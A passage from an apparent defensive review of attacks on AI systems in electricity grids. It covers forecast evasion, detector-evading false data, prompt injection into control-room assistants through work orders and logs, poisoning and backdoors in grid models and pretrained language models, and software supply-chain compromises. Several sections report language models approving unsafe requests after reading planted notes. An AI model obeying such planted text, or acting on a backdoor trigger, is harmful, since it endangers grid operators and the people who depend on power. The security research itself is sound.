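However, the simulated plans had very little room for error. In one run, a stage failed because demand was 2,844 kW when the plan allowed for 2,822 kW, a difference of 0.8%. That is well below the 3% error that many grid operators accept on a normal day, and demand after a blackout is harder to predict. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate when nobody attacks it. A real plan with so little spare capacity could fail without an attacker, and one with enough capacity for ordinary errors would also withstand some attacks. Chao and colleagues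 recommend keeping reserves for this purpose.

A large forecast error doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) studied factories that save money by shifting production to hours when electricity is cheap. The attacker had full knowledge of the neural network that predicted the next day's German electricity prices. One attack moved the predicted prices as far as possible from the original forecast. The other tried to invert the forecast's pattern of high and low prices, so that expensive hours looked cheap.

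The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factories more. An example with three hours priced at €40, €60 and €80 shows why. If the attacker adds €30 to each forecast price, the forecast is badly wrong, but the factory still runs in the cheapest hour. Swapping the first and last prices leaves the average unchanged but makes the factory run in the most expensive hour.

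Without an attack, the most flexible factory saved 8.3% of its electricity costs. When the attacker changed the inputs by at most a tenth of their standard deviation (a measure of normal variation), factories kept about 90% of their savings. Changes five times as large could wipe out the savings. Kortmann and Cramer judged from graphs of the altered data that people would easily notice these larger changes, but did not test this with people.

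Attacks can also target other forecasts, according to a review of earlier research. Ruan and colleagues found that false wind and solar forecasts could cause high costs and possibly instability when grid software used them to set plant outputs. Yang and colleagues found wind forecasts especially vulnerable at high wind speeds, when a grid with many turbines depends most on those forecasts. Another attack targeted forecasts of inertia, the energy in the grid's spinning rotors, and significantly raised the cost of running the grid.

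### Classifiers, detectors and controllers

An attacker can deceive a model that classifies grid states as stable or unstable by changing the input just enough to cross the boundary between the two classes. A state far from the boundary needs a large change, which people or other software may notice, but a state close to it may need only a tiny one. The attack is therefore easiest when the grid is near its limits, which is also when a wrong answer does the most harm.

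Utilities can also train a model to detect false data injection, since the residual check can't. An attacker then has to deceive both the detection model and the residual check, which turns out to be difficult. In a 2026 task force report for IEEE, the engineering association, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues describe tests of attacks that had worked well on image classifiers (*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*). The altered readings set off the residual check before they deceived the detection model often enough to be useful. These attacks are harder on a grid because meter readings have to obey its physics, while a few pixels in a photo can be inconsistent with each other without causing a problem.

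More careful attacks start with false readings that already pass the residual check and alter them only in ways that keep them consistent. These attacks can evade both defences, but they tend to have less effect. In the two-meter example, suppose a learned detector flags a sudden jump of 20 MW. Reducing the addition to only one meter would increase the residual, so the attacker has to reduce both additions, perhaps to 12 MW. This makes the attack harder to detect but brings the false estimate closer to the truth. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks which evade detection more often generally lose more of their intended effect.

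An attacker can falsify the readings a controller relies on, causing it to take the wrong physical action. For example, suppose a controller corrects half of any voltage deviation at each step, and the grid's voltage is exactly right. An attacker adds 2% to every reading. The controller lowers the voltage by 1%, then by another 0.5%, and continues until the true voltage is 2% too low and the false reading shows the correct voltage. A conventional controller would make the same mistake, but a learned controller may also respond to a small, carefully chosen change in its readings with a large action. Zografopoulos and colleagues list "unsafe or destabilizing control actions" as the potential result of an attack on autonomous grid control.

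### Instructions hidden in text

Language models have a different weakness, because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in that material so that the model treats it as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect ones, in which the attacker puts the text in a document, email or database record that the model reads later. If the model is part of an AI agent, the text can influence which software tool the agent uses, which values it enters and how it interprets the results.

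The indirect version is the greater concern for a control room, because an outsider with no access to the room may still be able to write something that an assistant will read. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, work tickets and alarm notes as possible routes. In the paper's example, someone alters a work order so that it instructs an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a fault code. The resulting command would be correctly formatted and name a real line, so software that checks only the format would let it through. An instruction planted in the outage notes that CAISO's Genie reads could hide a conflict between outages, but it couldn't switch a line, because Genie only advises staff.

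*Agreement Is Not Assurance* also had Anthropic's Claude language models decide whether to approve the solar plants' requests. The models often compared the estimate with independent meter readings without being told to. But both a planted note and an ordinary mistake in the records of how the plants were connected led them to approve unsafe requests. An automatic check outside the models blocked nearly all of these approvals. Xia also cites NRT-Bench, an experiment in which attackers talked teams of language models into losing critical safety functions in a simulated nuclear control room.

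An earlier study, *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024), gave five language models raw energy data and told them to reveal only summaries. The researchers got all five to disclose everything by wording their questions carefully. Those models are now old, so the result doesn't show how common the weakness is today.

Outside the grid, Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested assistants that help security staff read computer logs. An intruder can plant instructions in the parts of a log they control, such as the usernames they try. On average, the planted instructions worked 26.6% of the time against assistants without special defences. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and one type of attack on them succeeded 96% of the time. This is relevant to control rooms because summarising alarms and outages is one of the first jobs grid operators are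 giving to language models.

### How realistic are the attackers?

The studies with the most detailed results on numerical data give their attackers a lot of help:

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes | How the false data stay plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The full network model | Some of the meters | They fit the linear network equations |
| Chao and colleagues | The full forecasting model, or its answers to repeated queries | Weather inputs | Only a few values change, each within a fixed range |
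| Kortmann and Cramer | The full forecasting model | Inputs to the price forecast | Changes are small, and solar output at night is ruled out |
| Xia | The operator's model and all its measurements | Readings from solar plants | They barely affect the standard tests for bad data |

All four papers describe an attacker with full knowledge, and only Chao and colleagues also describe one without it. None tested whether a control-room operator would notice the false data or question the resulting decision.

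According to *HKD-ACPA* (2026), most existing attacks on learned grid models require either full access to the model or repeated queries while it is running. That paper studies an attacker who has only local measurements and a record of the model's past outputs. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) also studies an attacker with limited knowledge of the system. *QSTAformer* (2025), which concerns a model for judging voltage stability, leaves out black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model's internals, on the grounds that they pose a limited threat to power systems. However, an outsider is unlikely to have more than black-box access.

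Studies also differ in whether the altered data must obey the power flow equations. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) doesn't require this for most of its altered data, though its simulated grids include an attacker who follows the equations. Where a residual check runs before the model, attacks that ignore the equations probably make the model look more vulnerable than it is.

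Assuming a strong attacker is still reasonable, because secrets leak, employees can turn against their company, and many utilities may use the same vendor's model, so one stolen copy could expose them all. A defence that works against someone with full knowledge should also work against someone with less. But such a test measures how badly a model can fail, not the likelihood of an attack. When the simulated attacker succeeds 95% of the time, the risk to a utility also depends on how many people could get into that attacker's position.

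An intruder who can change readings inside a substation may also be able to operate its equipment, which would be simpler than deceiving a model. The attackers who cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 used the utilities' own control systems to open breakers and didn't need to deceive an estimator. Evasion makes more sense for an attacker who can reach only the data, or who wants the damage to look like an accident.

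For this reason, inputs from outside the utility deserve the most attention. Chao and colleagues note that weather data often come from other companies over public networks, without strong protection against tampering. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 security flaws in the solar inverters and cloud platforms of three major manufacturers. Some of these flaws could have let an attacker take over many devices.

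All the attack results above come from simulations or other tests, not from working grids, so they don't show that anyone has carried out an evasion attack on a model that a utility uses. But a lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack on a forecast would look like a bad forecast, and utilities rarely have a reason to look for an attacker behind one.

### Protecting the readings

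The most obvious defence is to authenticate the data. A sensor can attach a cryptographic signature to each reading, which lets the control centre verify that the reading came from that sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. This stops an attacker who controls only the communications link. It doesn't help if the attacker controls the sensor, which can then sign false readings, or manipulates what the sensor measures, for example by holding a heater next to a thermometer. Many field devices are also too old to sign readings, so utilities would have to replace them or add equipment.

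Under the m − n rule, a utility must secure at least n meters to prevent undetectable false readings. If it secures fewer, more than m − n remain open to attack, and someone who controls all of those can always construct such readings. The 300-node test network has about 300 unknowns in the linear model, so the utility would have to secure about 300 of its 1,122 meters, and they would have to be the right ones. Securing fewer would still make an attack harder, because the attacker would have fewer meters to choose from.

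Another defence is to compare the data with a source that the attacker doesn't control. Xia's version uses customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel. Suppose the voltage limit is 1.05 times the normal voltage, and a request would raise the voltage by 0.01. The false estimate puts the present voltage at 1.035, so the request looks safe. But a smart meter near the solar plant reads 1.046. The request would raise that to 1.056, which is over the limit, so the check rejects it.

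With four such readings, the check approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under attack, down from 95%. But it also rejected 22% of safe requests when nobody was attacking. All of these were within 1% of the voltage limit, so the share would be lower in normal operation, where most requests aren't so close. Each wrong rejection means a solar plant produces less than it could or a person has to review the case.

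In Xia's test, the software caught more unsafe requests when it used the four extra readings in a separate check than when it fed them into the state estimator, which combined them with the false ones. With both methods set to reject the same share of safe requests, the separate check let through 8% of unsafe requests and the estimator 32%.

Xia then tailored attacks to each defence. One made the software underestimate how much a request would raise the voltage, so Xia changed the check to prevent this. After that change, the tailored attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests past the separate check and 78% past the improved estimator. The 20% figure better indicates how the check would perform against an attacker who knows how it works than the 3.1% figure does. Both figures assume that the attacker can't change the smart meter readings.

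Forecasts can use the same approach, with weather data from a second provider. The two providers must be independent, or the second may repeat the error the attacker introduced.

### Making the model harder to deceive

Engineers can also change the model through adversarial training, in which they generate false inputs like those an attacker might use and train the model to give the right answer anyway. Kortmann and Cramer cite a study of solar forecasts, by Tang and colleagues, and one of wind forecasts, by Heinrich and colleagues. Both found that adversarial training made the forecasts harder to manipulate but less accurate in normal use. This trade-off is natural because a model that reacts less to false changes in the weather also tends to react less to real ones. A utility would have to pay for extra reserve or fuel every day to make up for the lost accuracy, even if no attack ever came.

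The protection may not last either. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that such training mainly helps against the attacks engineers included in it. Grid models often run for a long time without changes, and an attacker who can observe one for months can look for inputs that still deceive it.

A certified bound gives a stronger guarantee, because it is a mathematical proof that input changes up to a given size can't move the output by more than a given amount. The proof is short for the forecast with 100 temperature readings, which can't move by more than 250 MW if no reading is off by more than 0.5 °C. The grid operator could then hold 250 MW of extra reserve or look for better temperature data. For a neural network, the calculation can be as slow as the search for the worst violation in optimal power flow. Faster methods may give a bound far above the true worst case, and the operator would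 then pay for reserve it doesn't need. Here too, the guarantee covers only the specified range. If the attacker shifts every reading by 1 °C, the forecast can move by 500 MW.

A third approach, called moving target defence, is to keep changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Some grids have devices that can alter how easily power flows along a line, which changes the matrix H. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 50 MW, and the attacker plans to add 10 MW to both readings. The operator then adjusts the lines so that they carry 60 and 40 MW. A real increase of 20 MW would now appear as 12 MW on one line and 8 MW on the other, so the two equal additions no longer match a real increase. The best estimate differs from the readings by about 1.5 and 2.3 MW.

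Whether that sets off an alarm depends on how accurate the meters are. If they are often off by 1 MW, the attack might still go unnoticed, and the operator would have to make a larger adjustment, which costs more because it moves power away from its cheapest route. Utilities can apply the same idea to learned detectors by running several different ones and combining their votes, because inputs that deceive one model often fail against another. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a combination of both methods that needs fewer detectors and smaller adjustments to the lines. An attacker who learns the new settings quickly enough can still adapt.

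### Screening text and checking commands

Defences against prompt injection have had limited success. Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence reduced the average success rate of planted instructions from 26.6% to 11.8%. At that rate, an attacker who can plant text in many log entries would still succeed fairly often.

Rafy compared a filter that looks for suspicious phrases with software that simulates each command on a model of the grid before carrying it out. In his test, the filter let through 210 of 421 unsafe commands because it missed instructions that were disguised or hidden in procedures. The simulation let through none. A program stood in for the language model and chose unsafe commands at random, at a rate Rafy had set to 84%, so that rate doesn't show how easily attackers can deceive an actual assistant.

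The perfect score also depended on a perfect grid model, because the same model was used to label commands as unsafe and to choose which to block. When the lines' real limits were 20% lower than the software assumed, the check accepted 30% of unsafe commands. This kind of physical check has an advantage over a filter because it doesn't have to recognise the attacker's text. But it relies on measurements and network records, so an attacker who can falsify those can deceive both the check and the assistant.

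## How can an attacker corrupt a model in training, or extract secrets from it?

If an attacker alters a model's training data, the model stays wrong until someone notices and retrains it on clean records, whereas false live inputs mislead it only while they keep arriving. A trained model also retains traces of its training data, some of which an attacker may be able to recover.

### How false records become false predictions

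Grid models learn from meter readings, weather feeds, maintenance records and staff feedback, such as whether a model's warning was right. An attacker could corrupt a model through any of these sources. For example, a customer can tamper with a meter, an intruder in the maintenance database can change equipment from "worn" to "healthy", and someone with a stolen password can mark true warnings as false alarms.

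A false record has more effect when the model has few similar records, so forecasts for extreme weather are the easiest to corrupt. Suppose a model forecasts demand on very cold mornings by averaging the 20 coldest hours in five years of data. If an attacker lowers five of those readings by 4,000 MW each, the forecast falls by 5 × 4,000 / 20 = 1,000 MW. The attacker has changed only about 0.01% of the 43,800 hourly readings, and forecasts for ordinary days are as good as before.

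Regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to corrupt a model. In *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on grid models, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) link the grid's need for fast, frequent updates to more opportunities for attackers. Models that give more weight to recent data are especially exposed. With the 2% daily discount from the earlier retraining example, the latest week carries 13% of the total weight, compared with 0.6% if three years of data were weighted equally.

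An electricity thief could exploit a detector's regular retraining by lowering their meter readings gradually. Suppose a detector flags any week in which a household's metered consumption is more than 10% below its average for the previous eight weeks. A customer who makes the meter under-report by a further 1% each week never triggers it, because each update with the lower readings also lowers the average. After a year, the meter reports 41% less than the household uses.

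Agah and colleagues review research on several such targets. Takiddin and colleagues showed that poisoned meter data can make electricity-theft detectors give wrong results. Liang and colleagues damaged demand forecasts by altering past demand, past temperatures or both, even with attack detectors in place. Gunn and colleagues poisoned a program that was learning to set electricity prices, and the attack could make the program lose money or increase peak demand. The review doesn't give the share of data altered or the size of the effects. Agah and colleagues say researchers have studied poisoning less than evasion because they usually assume that training is secure. That assumption is fair for a utility that trains its own model on data it controls, but not for one that buys models or learns from customers' devices.

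### Backdoors that pass ordinary tests

Engineers can usually notice poisoning that makes a model less accurate overall if they test the model on clean data. If the test data come from the same falsified meters as the training data, the model may look accurate because it correctly predicts false readings.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model fails only when a chosen trigger is present. DOE's 2024 report gives the example of a model that checks equipment for wear but never calls for maintenance when shown a particular image. To plant a backdoor, an attacker could add photos of worn parts to the training data, all with the same small mark and the label "no maintenance needed". The model would learn to treat the mark as a sign that a part is healthy. A test on 10,000 ordinary photos wouldn't reveal this, because none of them contains the mark.

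Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, planted a backdoor in models that identify which line has a fault. A change to a single input value triggered it. They tested the attack using 1,642 simulated cases from a 68-node test grid. After they altered 10% of the training data (about 130 cases), the models identified the attacker's chosen line as faulty more than 98% of the time when the trigger was present. Operators who relied on this result could send a crew to the wrong place or switch off a healthy line.

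Accuracy without the trigger fell by 0.04% for one neural network and 1.81% for another, too little to raise suspicion in most tests. It fell by 9.31% for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, so the attack would be much easier to notice in that model. The attack also involved altering one in ten training examples, which is a large share for an outsider.

An attacker who corrupts a forecasting model can choose the error that does the most damage. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, put backdoors into models that forecast local wind and solar output, then had software use the forecasts to run four simulated distribution networks. When the software scheduled batteries and power purchases, triggering the backdoor raised costs to 18.5% above the best possible result, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. In a more complex task that included car charging,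 the share of voltages outside the permitted range rose from 0.14% to 0.48%.

The damage was therefore mostly financial. In one case, a forecast that overestimated solar power left a battery undercharged, so the network had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt car charging. If the operator couldn't limit the charging in real time, the software found no workable schedule. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the training data they altered. Their method trains the forecasting model and the trigger together, which would be easier for a dishonest vendor than for an outsider.

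In both experiments, the attacker needs access twice: once to poison the training data and again to insert the trigger into live data.

### When many owners train one model

Federated learning lets several data owners train a model together without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to each owner, called a client. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the suggested changes, which the server averages into a new version. This keeps raw meter readings with the clients, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the data behind each suggested change.

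Plain averaging gives a single dishonest client great influence. If nine clients suggest raising one of the model's internal numbers by 1 and the tenth suggests lowering it by 99, the average lowers it by 9.

In *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022) measured the effect using a year of half-hourly readings from Australian homes. They divided the training data among ten clients and let the attacker either falsify the clients' data or send false updates directly. Their defence has each client send only the direction of each change it suggests, and the server follows the majority. A suggested change of −99 then counts as one vote, the same as −1. The table gives the average forecast error in percent.

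| Clients the attacker controls | False data, no defence | False updates, no defence | False data, direction only | False updates, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 18.2 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 25.7 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 38.9 | 42.2 | 17.3 | 14.1 |

One bad client roughly doubled the error, and the defence removed nearly all of that increase. But each client here held a tenth of the data, from about 21 households. If 10,000 homes were separate clients, an attacker would need to control 1,000 of them to have the same share. A security flaw in a popular meter could make that possible.

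Voting is also less reliable when honest clients disagree, as homes with different habits will. If eight honest clients split five to three, two dishonest ones can force a tie. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2024) warns that common defences of this type can fail when clients conspire.

### Backdoors in pretrained language models

Few utilities will train a language model from scratch. Stewart and colleagues describe transfer learning, in which engineers take a large pretrained model and adapt its final layers to a new task. This saves the utility time and computing power, but the adapted model may keep a backdoor from the original.

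Hosting a model privately can keep a utility's questions and documents from outsiders, but it doesn't remove a backdoor already in the model. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, offers other rural cooperatives a private AI platform called VoltWrite, which it presents as avoiding the cybersecurity risks of open public models. If the model behind such a platform started from someone else's pretrained version, any backdoor in that version would still be there.

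Much of the text used for pretraining comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples across the model sizes they tested. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The poisoned samples were meant to make a model write gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

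The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Gibberish would be a nuisance in a control room, but producing it is a much simpler behaviour than approving an unsafe switching plan. Souly and colleagues did not establish how many poisoned documents a more complex behaviour would need, or test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

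Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of small models, then used entirely clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally on the target's machine. The largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger, while the smallest did so for only 13.1%. An 8% chance per attempt would be enough to reach the 92.7% figure. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

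The 0.1% poisoned in Hu's experiment was about 100 million tokens, or pieces of words, far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work on the far larger models that companies sell.

Clean training can disable some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one during fine-tuning, a later stage that teaches a model how to respond, by poisoning 2% of the examples of refusals. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time until a further round of clean training on preferred and rejected answers disabled it. The same type of training hardly affected Hu's backdoor, so a utility can't count on its own clean training to remove a backdoor it has inherited.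 The two backdoors differed in when they were planted and what they did, and the experiments don't show which difference mattered.

### What a finished model can give away

Attackers may also want to extract private or confidential data from a model. Smart meter data can show when a home is occupied and when its residents sleep and wake, according to research that Husnoo and colleagues cite, and more frequent readings reveal more. Models trained on network data may contain information about line ratings or weak points that utilities keep confidential. Language models can sometimes repeat passages from their training text, which could include outage notes or operating procedures.

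In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often make smaller errors on records they were trained on. Suppose a forecast is unusually accurate for 80% of the households in its training data and 40% of other households. If half of the households the attacker is considering were in the data, an unusually accurate forecast raises the probability that a given household was in it from 50% to 67%. If only one in 100 was, the probability rises from 1% to 2%. Learning that a household was in the data may be harmless, unless the data came from a sensitive group, such as homes with medical equipment.

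Reconstruction attacks recover the data themselves. Federated learning is vulnerable because a client's update depends on its readings. For example, a forecasting model might multiply each reading by a weight, add up the results and add a constant. If a client trains on one example, the change to each weight is proportional to the reading times the forecast error, and the change to the constant is proportional to the error alone. Dividing the change in a weight by the change in the constant therefore gives the exact reading. If the changes are 0.8, 1.2 and 8.4 for the weights and 4 for the constant, the readings were 0.2, 0.3 and 2.1 kW. If an update combines many examples, this division gives only a weighted average of their readings, so the attacker needs more elaborate methods.

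Model inversion works from a model's outputs instead. The one-neuron network used earlier to illustrate verification predicts the flow on a line rated at 100 MW. Someone who can query it at different levels of demand will see the predicted flow rise by 1 MW per megawatt of demand up to 104 MW, and by only 0.1 MW after that. They can estimate the line's rating from where the slope changes.

An attacker could learn much more from a neural network that computes flows across a whole grid. By raising the input at each node by 1 MW in turn, the attacker could see how the flow on every line responds. For a grid with 300 nodes, about 300 queries would give an approximate linear model of the grid, which the attacker needs to make false meter readings consistent with each other. The linear model would include the neural network's errors, so the false readings might still set off an alarm.

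With enough queries, an attacker can copy the whole model. A linear forecasting model with 100 inputs has 101 unknown parameters, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to reproduce it exactly. Copying a neural network takes many more queries and usually produces only an approximate copy, but the attacker can still use it as the substitute model in a grey-box attack.

There is much less evidence from energy data on extraction than on poisoning. Husnoo and colleagues cite as a known danger that attackers can reconstruct raw data from model updates, but their results measure forecast error, not how much of a household's data an attacker could recover.

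### Keeping poison out, and finding it afterwards

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. If a utility learns that a group of meters was compromised, it can use this record to find and delete their readings, then retrain the model. Provenance would also help expose an intruder who edited maintenance records. It wouldn't expose a customer whose tampered meter sends false readings, because the record would correctly list that meter as the source. A utility also has no practical way to trace all the web pages used to train a pretrained language model.

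Screening for outliers works best against crude attacks. Chen and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored 0.78 and 0.82 against an older method that poisons half of the samples, but only 0.504 and 0.505 against the new backdoor. The researchers assumed that separate vendors manage the solar and wind data and can't see each other's, so they left out the useful check of comparing a solar plant's readings with those of its neighbours. Stricter screening could also delete genuine readings from a record freeze, because those are outliers too, and they are the examples most needed for forecasting.

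A utility can also compare a new model with a trusted one trained on data that engineers have checked. The trusted model should stay fixed, because a slow attack changes little from one update to the next. The electricity thief's readings would look normal compared with last month's but 41% too low compared with last year's. But a family's new solar panels could cause the same gap, so someone has to investigate.

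Such a comparison won't reveal a backdoor if it uses only ordinary inputs. On the 33-node network, the backdoored forecasting model had a mean squared error of 0.050 on clean data, close to the clean model's 0.046. Running the trusted model alongside the new one in live operation is more useful, since their outputs should diverge when the trigger appears. This works only if the trusted model doesn't have the same backdoor, and two products built on the same pretrained model may share one.

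### Limiting what a model reveals

Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single household has much influence on the result. For training procedure M, two datasets D and D′ that differ in one household's records, and any set S of possible results, it requires

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about that household. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including the household can make a result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 5, including it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, so the label "differentially private" means little without the values of ε and δ.

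Adding noise reduces accuracy less when an average covers more households. Suppose a utility publishes the average demand of 1,000 homes, each using between 0 and 10 kW. One home can change the average by at most 0.01 kW. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, a standard formula gives noise of about 0.1 kW, or 10% of the result if the homes use 1 kW on average. For 100,000 homes, the noise would be only 0.1%. Strong protection therefore reduces accuracy less in a regional forecast than in a forecast for one neighbourhood. Each further release from the same data weakens the privacy guarantee, and federated training involves many rounds of updates.

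Husnoo and colleagues include differential privacy noise in their framework and report the same 9.7% error as for ordinary federated training, but they write that choosing the right amount of noise remains a significant challenge. Even the right amount protects individual households but not facts about the grid. A line's rating, for example, affects thousands of records, so hiding any one of them doesn't hide the rating.

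Limits on queries can slow someone mapping the network or copying a model. With a limit of 100 queries a day, mapping the 300-node grid would take three days instead of minutes, and the unusual pattern of queries might attract attention. But planning engineers may legitimately run thousands of cases, and an attacker with several accounts can split the queries among them. A limit also wouldn't stop an attacker who trains a substitute model on similar historical data, as the attacker in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) does for a Swiss demand forecast.

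## How can the software and hardware behind the AI be compromised?

A model with clean training data and accurate answers can still be dangerous to install, because it runs on software and hardware that many other organisations made. An attacker who tampers with one of those parts may be able to run their own program on a utility's computers while the model's predictions stay correct.

### The chain behind one forecast

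Suppose a vendor sells a demand forecasting product to 40 utilities, and most of the product's code came from outside the vendor. The table covers the product from the chip to the control room. An intruder has a foothold when they can run programs on one computer in a network and look for a way into others.

| Part of the chain | What an attacker could change | Who might notice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
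| Chips | Their built-in software, or the driver that lets programs use them | The chip maker or a specialist laboratory | Foothold |
| Operating system | A system file or an update | Its maker or a security company | Foothold |
| Open-source libraries | Code that runs when someone installs or starts the library | The library's maintainers or outside researchers | Foothold, often at the vendor first |
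| Model repository | The model's numbers, or code inside the model file | The repository's scanners or the vendor | Wrong forecasts from altered numbers, a foothold from code |
| Vendor's build system | The finished product, after engineers have reviewed its source code | The vendor, if it rebuilds the product and compares | Either, at all 40 utilities |
| Vendor's cloud service | Forecasts, stored data or passwords | The vendor or the cloud company | Wrong forecasts, or a foothold if the service can log in to the utility |
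| Utility's server | Settings, input data or stored passwords | The utility's security staff | Either |
| Link to OT | Whatever crosses the link | OT engineers or control-room operators | A bad schedule if only forecasts cross, control of equipment if commands do |

The utility is well placed to notice problems only in the last two rows of the table. For problems in the rows above, it depends on companies and volunteers it may never have heard of.

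An AI system's authority over the grid is a misleading measure of what an attacker could do after compromising the system. A forecast that only advises staff can't open a breaker, but malicious code inside the forecasting program can use every permission that program has. If the server stores a password for a system closer to the control room, the attacker gets that password too.

### Why DOE treats this as a separate category

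DOE lists compromise of the AI software supply chain separately from attacks on AI systems. The distinction is useful partly because the two call for different skills and repairs. Evasion and poisoning exploit the way a model learns from or responds to data, while most supply chain attacks use ordinary hacking techniques that would work equally well on a billing program. A utility needs a clean model after a poisoning attack, but if malicious code has run on a server, the utility has to rebuild the server and change every password the code could have read, even if the model is fine.

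The two categories overlap when a vendor downloads a pretrained model that has learned a backdoor from poisoned data. The backdoor arrives through the supply chain, but a virus scanner doesn't detect it because the file contains no malicious code. An intruder in a build system could also replace a good model with a backdoored one. The utility would then need the model replaced and the intruder removed, because an intruder who still had access could swap the model again.

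### How a model file can run a program

Pickle, a common Python format for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding a trained model along with the numbers that mostly make it up. The numbers can't do anything by themselves, but the instructions can make Python call almost any function. While rebuilding a working model, a malicious file can start a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. This can happen as soon as someone loads the file, even if nobody uses the model to make a forecast.

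In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two such models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, which was itself broken into in July 2026. The attackers had put the harmful instructions at the start of each pickle file and broken the rest. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so it ran the harmful ones, which opened a connection to an outside computer, before it reached the error. The repository's scanner failed to flag the files. ReversingLabs thought the models were probably a test of the method.

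Attackers can also use software packages, whose code can run when someone installs them or when another program loads them. They usually publish a new package with a tempting name and hope that people install it. In January 2025, for example, someone uploaded two fake DeepSeek packages to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, but they had only about 200 downloads before their removal. Putting malicious code into a package that people already use is much more effective. PyPI describes how attackers did this in December 2024 to Ultralytics, a popular image recognition library, through the project's automated build process. A utility would use image recognition to find damaged equipment in inspection photos.

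### Two attacks on one AI library

The largest recent cases involve LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models from many companies. An AI assistant in a control room could easily depend on such a program without the utility knowing.

In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that developers use to search their software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, and the attackers obtained a key that let them publish on PyPI in LiteLLM's name. They released two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and other keys. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), these versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the time as about 40 minutes. But at the usual rate of 1,700 installs a minute, all versions together would have had only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, so PyPI's time fits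 the download count better.

A bug in the attackers' malware exposed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The security company CloudSEK later found that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and potentially 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. According to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, CloudSEK stressed that exposure doesn't prove that anyone broke in. Deleting the bad version doesn't end the risk, because a stolen key works until its owner cancels it.

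In May, another attack compromised more than 170 JavaScript packages and two on PyPI, including the official package of the AI company Mistral. A second LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package, which shows how avoiding unnecessary libraries reduces a product's exposure to such attacks.

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but attackers succeeded again on 21 October 2026. This time, LiteLLM said, its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that this version was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and for longer in Docker images, which are ready-to-run software packages. The malicious code was in files that Python reads at startup, so it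 ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM. If a utility had installed that version alongside a separate forecasting program, just starting the forecast could have launched the malware.

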